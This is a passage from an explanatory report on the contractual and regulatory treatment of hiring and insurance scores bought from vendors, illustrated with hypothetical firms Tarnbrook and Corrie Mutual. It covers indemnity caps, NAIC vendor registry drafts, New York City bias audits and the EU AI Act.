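Notice of changes matters because a model update can make Tarnbrook's tests out of date. If Tarnbrook tested version 3 of the model and the vendor switched to version 4 in March, the test is poor evidence about anyone Tarnbrook rejected in April. The duty to help with disputes has to outlast the contract, because applicants may sue years later, when Tarnbrook no longer pays the vendor and has little other influence over it.

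If a vendor's warranty proves false, Corrie can claim compensation for breach of contract, but it still has to answer to the drivers and the regulator. For example, the vendor might promise that drivers agreed to share their data with insurers when they had agreed only to get feedback on their driving.

### A $2 million claim and a $150,000 cap

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims that third parties bring. Most contracts also contain a liability cap, which limits the total that one party can owe the other. Vendors often set the cap at one year's fees.

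Suppose Tarnbrook pays its vendor $150,000 a year and loses a lawsuit over job A, where group Y received 44 fewer interviews than its share. If two in five interviews lead to a job, group Y missed out on about 18 jobs. If each job paid $20,000 a year more than the applicants earned elsewhere, three years of lost pay comes to $1.08 million. With $920,000 for the applicants' lawyers, Tarnbrook owes $2 million.

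| What the contract provides | Vendor pays | Tarnbrook pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity, no cap | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity capped at five years' fees | $750,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Indemnity capped at one year's fee | $150,000 | $1,850,000 |
| No indemnity | $0 | $2,000,000 |

Under the one-year cap, Tarnbrook pays 92.5% of the claim, even if the fault was entirely in the vendor's model. Tarnbrook's legal fees might add another $400,000. If the cap also applies to those fees, the vendor still pays only $150,000, and Tarnbrook's total rises to $2.25 million.

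Two other clauses can reduce the vendor's payment to nothing. Some caps equal the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, so if Tarnbrook cancelled the service 13 months earlier, the cap is zero. Some indemnities exclude claims arising from the customer's use of the product. Nobody suffers discrimination from a hiring score until an employer uses it, so a vendor could argue that this exclusion covers almost any claim.

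Vendors have good reason to insist on a cap on their liability. If the vendor has 100 customers like Tarnbrook, its annual revenue is $15 million. A fault in a shared model could lead to a $2 million claim against each customer, or $200 million in all. A promise to pay without limit might be worth little, because the vendor would go bankrupt before paying most of its customers. Tarnbrook may do better to ask for a higher cap only for discrimination and privacy claims, backed by insurance the vendor must prove it holds.

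### What a contract cannot shift

Chang sees contracts as the way employers and vendors divide the cost of liability between themselves. They cannot divide their duties to applicants this way, because the applicants never signed the contract. Applicants who win against Tarnbrook can collect the full $2 million from it, whatever the vendor has promised. If they successfully sue the vendor as an agent, the $150,000 cap does not limit what they can collect from the vendor either. The vendor might then seek reimbursement from Tarnbrook, since some contracts make the customer indemnify the vendor. Tarnbrook should look for such a clause before signing.

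Tarnbrook may not be able to shift all of the cost, either. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make another responsible party pay a share. Tarnbrook therefore cannot count on recovering anything from the vendor without a contract term, and some courts have refused to enforce such terms in related areas of civil rights law. In 2010, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states refused to let a property company recover from its architect the full cost of making apartments accessible to disabled people, reasoning that full indemnity would weaken the company's incentive to obey the law. In 2017, however, the appeals court for California and other western states let Los Angeles seek to recover the part of a loss that its contractors' own failures had caused.

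Neither of those cases involved a hiring score, but they suggest that courts are more likely to enforce a clause making the vendor pay for its own faults, such as an undisclosed input or an untested update, than one making it pay for everything. To use the narrower clause, Tarnbrook will need evidence of what the vendor did wrong, which it can get only if the contract also gives it audit rights and access to old versions of the model.

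Insurers face the same limit. If a regulator orders Corrie to refund $50 to each of 20,000 customers, Corrie has to pay them $1 million and change its prices. It can then ask the vendor for whatever the contract allows, but it cannot delay the refunds until the vendor pays.

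## Answering regulators who examine purchased scores

Before a regulator can order Corrie Mutual to refund $50 to its customers, it has to find out how the driving score affected their premiums. Corrie may have to explain the score before anyone complains about it, because insurance departments have regular opportunities to ask. Most states require car insurers to file their rates and pricing rules, and some don't let insurers use them until the department approves them. The department also typically examines an insurer's finances at least once every five years, and it can open a market conduct examination, a review of how the company treats its customers.

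Tarnbrook Stores generally files nothing before it starts scoring applicants. The EEOC usually learns of a hiring practice when a rejected applicant files a charge, which she has 180 or 300 days to do, depending on the state. By then the vendor may have replaced the model. Federal rules require employers to keep application records for only one year unless someone files a charge, while California's rules on automated hiring decisions require four years. Tarnbrook should keep them for at least five years, because applicants can bring some FCRA claims that late.

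Because employment regulators rely on complaints, they mostly hear about scores that applicants have already discovered, but an insurance department can ask about a score that no customer has heard of.

### The file to keep

Hiring and insurance regulators ask for much the same documents. A firm that waits for a request before collecting them will find that some no longer exist, so it should keep the following from the day it licenses a score.

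1. An inventory of purchased scores, with the vendor, the model version, the dates of use and the decisions each score affects.
2. The inputs to each score and their sources, with "unknown" wherever the vendor could not trace one.
3. The firm's reasons for treating the score as a consumer report or not, and any permissions and certifications that follow.
4. The contract, the questions the firm asked before signing it, and any that the vendor refused to answer.
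5. Tests of whether the score predicts anything among the firm's own customers or applicants.
6. Discrimination tests for each job or product, with the alternatives the firm considered and why it rejected them.
7. The rule that turns the score into a decision, such as Tarnbrook's cut-off of 3, and how often staff overruled it.
8. A log of individual decisions, with the score, the model version and the result.
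9. Notices, complaints, disputes and corrections.
10. The vendor's updates, and what the firm retested after each one.

The log is the most useful item in an examination because the examiner can use it to check the others. If an examiner picks 50 policies from March, Corrie should be able to show the score behind each premium and what the premium would have been without it. Corrie probably cannot supply the braking records behind those scores, but it can show that the contract requires the vendor to keep them. A written refusal from the vendor is also worth keeping, since it shows that Corrie asked and identifies whom the examiner can ask next.

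### Colorado and New York

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. Its examples of outside data include credit scores, purchasing habits and locations, so a driving score computed from phone records probably counts. Using data is unfair if the data correlates with a protected trait, its use disproportionately harms people with that trait, and the harm exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses.

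Suppose the driving score raises group Y's average premium by 10%. If group Y's claims are 10% higher than Corrie's other rating factors predict, the increase matches the losses. If they are only 4% higher, Corrie would struggle to justify the rest of the increase. Ordinary rating law does not usually require insurers to compare racial groups in this way.

The state's Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to have a written governance programme that the board oversees, an inventory of their outside data and models, a process for choosing and supervising vendors, and a way of testing for unfair discrimination. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to health insurers and insurers of private cars in October 2025. Insurers must also report to the insurance division every year, so the division receives some of this information without opening an examination.

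A draft rule of September 2023 described how life insurers would run the tests. They would estimate applicants' race and compare each group with white applicants. If a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points lower, or its premiums were at least 5% higher, the insurer would look for the variables that contributed to the gap. A life insurer that had bought a credit-based score could discover that the score was responsible, but it would need the vendor to identify which part of the credit history caused the gap.

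New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The department uses circular letters to explain how it reads existing law, so the letter creates no new offence, but examiners can be expected to follow it. In it, the department asks insurers to work through three steps before using outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing.

1. Check whether the score has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
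2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. Without one, the insurer should change what it is doing.
3. If there is a reason, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets the same need.

Corrie has evidence for each step. Its test showed that the score accounts for a $52 gap between two groups' premiums, and the lift of 1.3 is a reason to use the score anyway. But if the vendor can cut the gap by a third by dropping night trips, and still get a lift of 1.28, Corrie would find it hard to explain why it kept night trips in the score.

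The letter also covers scores that an insurer cannot inspect. An insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate, or on the vendor's own proprietary test. The letter's definition of external data excludes motor vehicle reports, so these requirements would apply to a driving score but not to a record of traffic violations.

### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

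The NAIC drafts texts that states may adopt, such as its 2023 bulletin on AI, but it cannot regulate insurers itself. The bulletin describes the documents a state insurance department may request in an investigation or examination (Carrier Management, 2023). For a purchased score, these include the insurer's contract with the vendor and records of its checks on the vendor and its own tests.

The NAIC has since written the standard set of questions for examiners that the bulletin lacked. It was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. In the first of its four parts, an insurer counts its AI systems in each area of its business, from marketing to reinsurance, and notes which models directly affect customers. If the answers suggest little risk, the regulator can stop there. Otherwise it can use the other parts to ask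 about the insurer's governance, its high-risk models and the data they use.

The count includes generalised linear models, which include ordinary regression and which insurers have long used for pricing. Corrie therefore cannot leave out a regression-based score just because people would not call it artificial intelligence.

Several questions concern vendors. The insurer has to describe how it tested vendors' systems and how it ensures it can explain them. According to the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the latest revision added a question on how the company oversees third-party models. It also suggests that regulators ask for a data dictionary, which lists every field a model uses and what it means. For the driving score, Corrie could enter one line, "driving score, 0 to 100". That would be accurate, but the examiner would learn nothing from it about braking,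 mileage or night trips unless the vendor supplied its own dictionary.

States can choose whether to use the supplement, and insurers can partly decide what it covers, because a regulator may let a company set its own threshold for which systems are material if it explains that threshold. Suppose Corrie counted only models that change its total premium income by more than 2%. A score that added $50 to half its customers' premiums and took $50 off the other half would leave total income unchanged, so Corrie might omit it. When regulators examine prices, they should ask for a threshold based on individual premiums.

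Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began trying out the questionnaire in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026). They have used it in market conduct and financial examinations and in more general inquiries, as NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported a plan for two more rounds of public comment and then a seventh version, which regulators would consider adopting at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

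### Why regulators proposed a registry of vendors

Regulators can learn from a questionnaire for insurers only what insurers know. At a meeting in August 2025, Jason Lapham, a Colorado regulator who chairs the NAIC's working group on third-party data and models, said regulators rarely have trouble getting information from insurers but often do with vendors. According to the NAIC minutes, he wanted to know what data vendors use, whether any of it should be off limits, what assumptions their models make, and whether insurers adjust the results afterwards. He gave the example of Colorado's dispute with the large vendor that answered only after the state drafted a ban.

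As a partial solution, New Hampshire and Nevada already let vendors file models through the electronic system that insurers use for rate filings, and insurers can then refer to the filed model. But Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, questioned how regulators could judge a vendor's governance from a rate filing. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania was concerned that regulators would not have time to review the models if every vendor filed them. Lapham agreed that states could already reject car and home insurers' rating models, but they lacked an efficient way to get the information they needed to decide.

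The working group's first answer was NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), a draft dated 9 December. A vendor would have had to register before insurers could use its data or models. It would first have the status "applied", then "applied with governance approval" once someone had assessed its procedures, and finally "registered". The draft left a blank for who would make that assessment. According to NAIC minutes from the same day, the group preferred registration to licensing because a licence would have involved extensive reporting and periodic examinations.

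Seven months later, the group published a much narrower text, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026).

| | Draft of 9 December 2025 | Draft of 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers use the data or model | Voluntary, in one registry hosted by the NAIC |
| Kinds of insurance | All | Property and casualty, such as home and car |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical treatment, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
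| Companies that sell only data | Covered | Covered |
| Filing the data or model | When a state asks, for example because of complaints or an opaque method | In the insurer's filing or a separate one, as the regulator requests |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may disallow the model | The state may stop insurers using the data or model |

### What changed between the drafts

The December draft drew 23 comment letters, which the working group discussed on 26 February 2026. Most supported consumer protection in principle, but many opposed mandatory registration. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned that vendors that do not focus exclusively on US insurers might be unwilling or unable to comply, leaving insurers without those vendors' products. Verisk, which sells data and models to insurers, estimated that there are hundreds and possibly thousands of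 vendors, and argued for starting with underwriting and pricing.

Consumer advocates disagreed about the burden. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared a light registration process to the forms a vendor already fills in for a new client. He also warned against narrowing the scope early, because poor data bought for marketing can cause unnoticed problems. Both points seem right for a registration that asks for contact details and existing documents. They are weaker if each state then reviews the vendor's procedures separately, because smaller vendors could least afford those reviews.

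The American Council of Life Insurers wanted registration to be voluntary and to exclude data vendors. According to the NAIC minutes, it argued that covering only model vendors would reduce complexity and improve consistency. The mutual insurers' association also wanted to exclude data vendors. Regulators could ask model vendors to document their inputs and might get much of the same information from fewer companies.

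This works only if there is a model vendor. Many car and home insurers build their own pricing models and buy the data that go into them. If Corrie bought braking records from a broker and wrote its own formula, excluding data vendors would mean regulators could ask only Corrie, which might not know where the records came from. The vendor that listed traffic violations without allowing for differences in state law is another reason to include companies that supply only data. McKenney had said in December that regulators might need to examine the accuracy of data from companies that sell no models.

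On 23 March 2026 the working group agreed to build a registry, beginning with pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that the group still expected to require registration. According to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*, the group left its drafters to decide whether registration should be compulsory and whether the text should become a model law or a bulletin. The July draft made registration voluntary. This first phase excluded life insurance but still covered data vendors.

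The July draft also counts the output of another company's model as data. Corrie's driving score would therefore be covered whether its vendor called it a model or a data product. The registry would record which insurers had bought the score, so a regulator who found a fault in it could identify the other insurers using it. A vendor that registered would promise to answer regulators' requests within set times, describe its data lineage, explain how consumers can correct their records, and report important changes.

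The draft drew eleven comment letters. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) records that commenters doubted registration would really be voluntary, because a state could ban a product. The objection is only partly right, because the draft allows a ban only when a vendor withholds information that a regulator requests. A vendor that never registered but answered every request could keep selling its score.

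Their objection to the annual attestation is stronger. A senior leader at the vendor would have to attest that its data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. But Corrie decides whether a score of 62 adds $50 or $500 to a premium, and the vendor may not know which. The vendor could more reasonably attest to what it controls, such as its list of sources, its tests and the accuracy of its answers to regulators.

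Commenters also worried about confidentiality. Under the July draft, if a vendor marked information as confidential, the NAIC would share it only with states that have legal authority to keep it secret. Some states may need new laws to get that authority, and until they have them, their regulators could see less of the registry than regulators in other states. Nevada's regulators proposed a sensible division at the 12 August meeting, according to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026). A model's mathematics and weights would stay confidential, but consumers could learn that an insurer had used a vendor and what data about them it had used.

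The group hoped to have a revised framework ready for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, and the NAIC scheduled its session for 16 November 2026. Adoption would not bind vendors unless states put the framework into effect, and some states might need legislation to require anything of companies they do not license.

### New York City's hiring audits

No comparable national system exists for hiring scores. The best-known substitute is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, must publish a summary of the results and must notify candidates.

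The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Broadly, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law applies if Tarnbrook's software rejects everyone who scores below 3, but Tarnbrook could conclude that it doesn't apply if recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors.

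For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score, counts everyone above it as selected, and calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But employers rarely hire everyone above the median.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 51% | 48% | 0.94 |
| At or above Tarnbrook's cut-off of 3 | 12% | 8% | 0.67 |

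Tarnbrook could comply with the law by publishing the first ratio while making its decisions at the second. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations don't cover age or disability, or test whether the score predicts performance. An audit can also pool several employers' data, despite the problems this causes.

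Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the 373 employers with no audit report may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them because of their recruiters' role. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law, which is what the study's title refers to.

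The city has not done much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's 311 helpline failed to route 75% of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These cases were only potential because a company may not owe an audit if its recruiters give the score little weight. Even so, two complaints in two years don't show how many employers comply.

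Even a careful audit reveals little about purchased data. The published summary must give the source of the data used to test the tool, which is different from the source of the data the tool uses to score people. A reader could learn that the auditor tested 40,000 past applications without learning that the vendor had added employment histories from a broker.

The impact ratio may also fail to reveal errors in those histories. Suppose 50% of one group and 45% of another would pass with correct records, a ratio of 0.90. If the broker's errors cause the tool to reject a tenth of the people in each group who should have passed, the rates fall to 45% and 40.5%. The ratio is still 0.90, so the audit result would be the same even if the tool had rejected hundreds of people because of false records.

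### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors to document a high-risk system before selling it. Tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk, as are systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act does not list car insurance, so Corrie's driving score would not be high-risk on that ground. The Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which would probably exclude a points table that people wrote by hand but would include a hiring model that learned from past applications.

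These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to release products early and change them little.

The Act divides the work between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it.

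| Tarnbrook's vendor, or a life insurer's | Tarnbrook or the life insurer |
|---|---|
| Manages risks and tests accuracy | Follows the vendor's instructions and monitors the system |
| Documents the origin of training data and checks them for bias | Makes sure that any data it supplies are relevant and representative |
| Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people to oversee it |
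| Keeps technical documentation for ten years | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database | Tells people that it is using the system in decisions about them |

Before first using the system, a life or health insurer also has to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Private employers generally do not have to, even though a hiring score can affect someone's life as much as an insurance premium can.

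The EU AI Act gives regulators more access than a published audit would. They can examine a high-risk system's documentation and, where necessary for their work, the data used to train and test it. They can demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A company that breaches its duty to provide this access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

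Despite these powers, vendors of hiring or insurance scores usually assess their own compliance, so a score can go on sale without any outsider having looked at its documents. A data broker that supplies only records is not the system's provider, so regulators would learn about the broker mainly from the vendor's account of its data. The accuracy of that account depends on how well the vendor has traced where the data came from.

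### What registration, audits and documents reveal

The driving scores that allegedly counted taxi and bus trips as driving are a useful test of these methods, because the error is in the data and the formula could still be working as designed.

| Method | What a regulator can discover | What it could reveal about the taxi trips |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who supplies a score, who is responsible for it and, under the NAIC's July draft, which insurers bought it | Which other insurers may have used the same records |
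| Bias audit | Whether groups' results differ in the data tested | Nothing, if taxi passengers are spread evenly among the groups |
| Documentation | Sources, intended use, tests and known weaknesses | That the vendor guessed who was driving, if it recorded this |

To measure the error, a regulator would have to compare the records with what happened, for example by asking 100 of Corrie's customers to check a month of their recorded trips. If 12 of them found taxi rides listed as driving, the vendor's documents could help explain why, and the registry would show which other insurers to contact.
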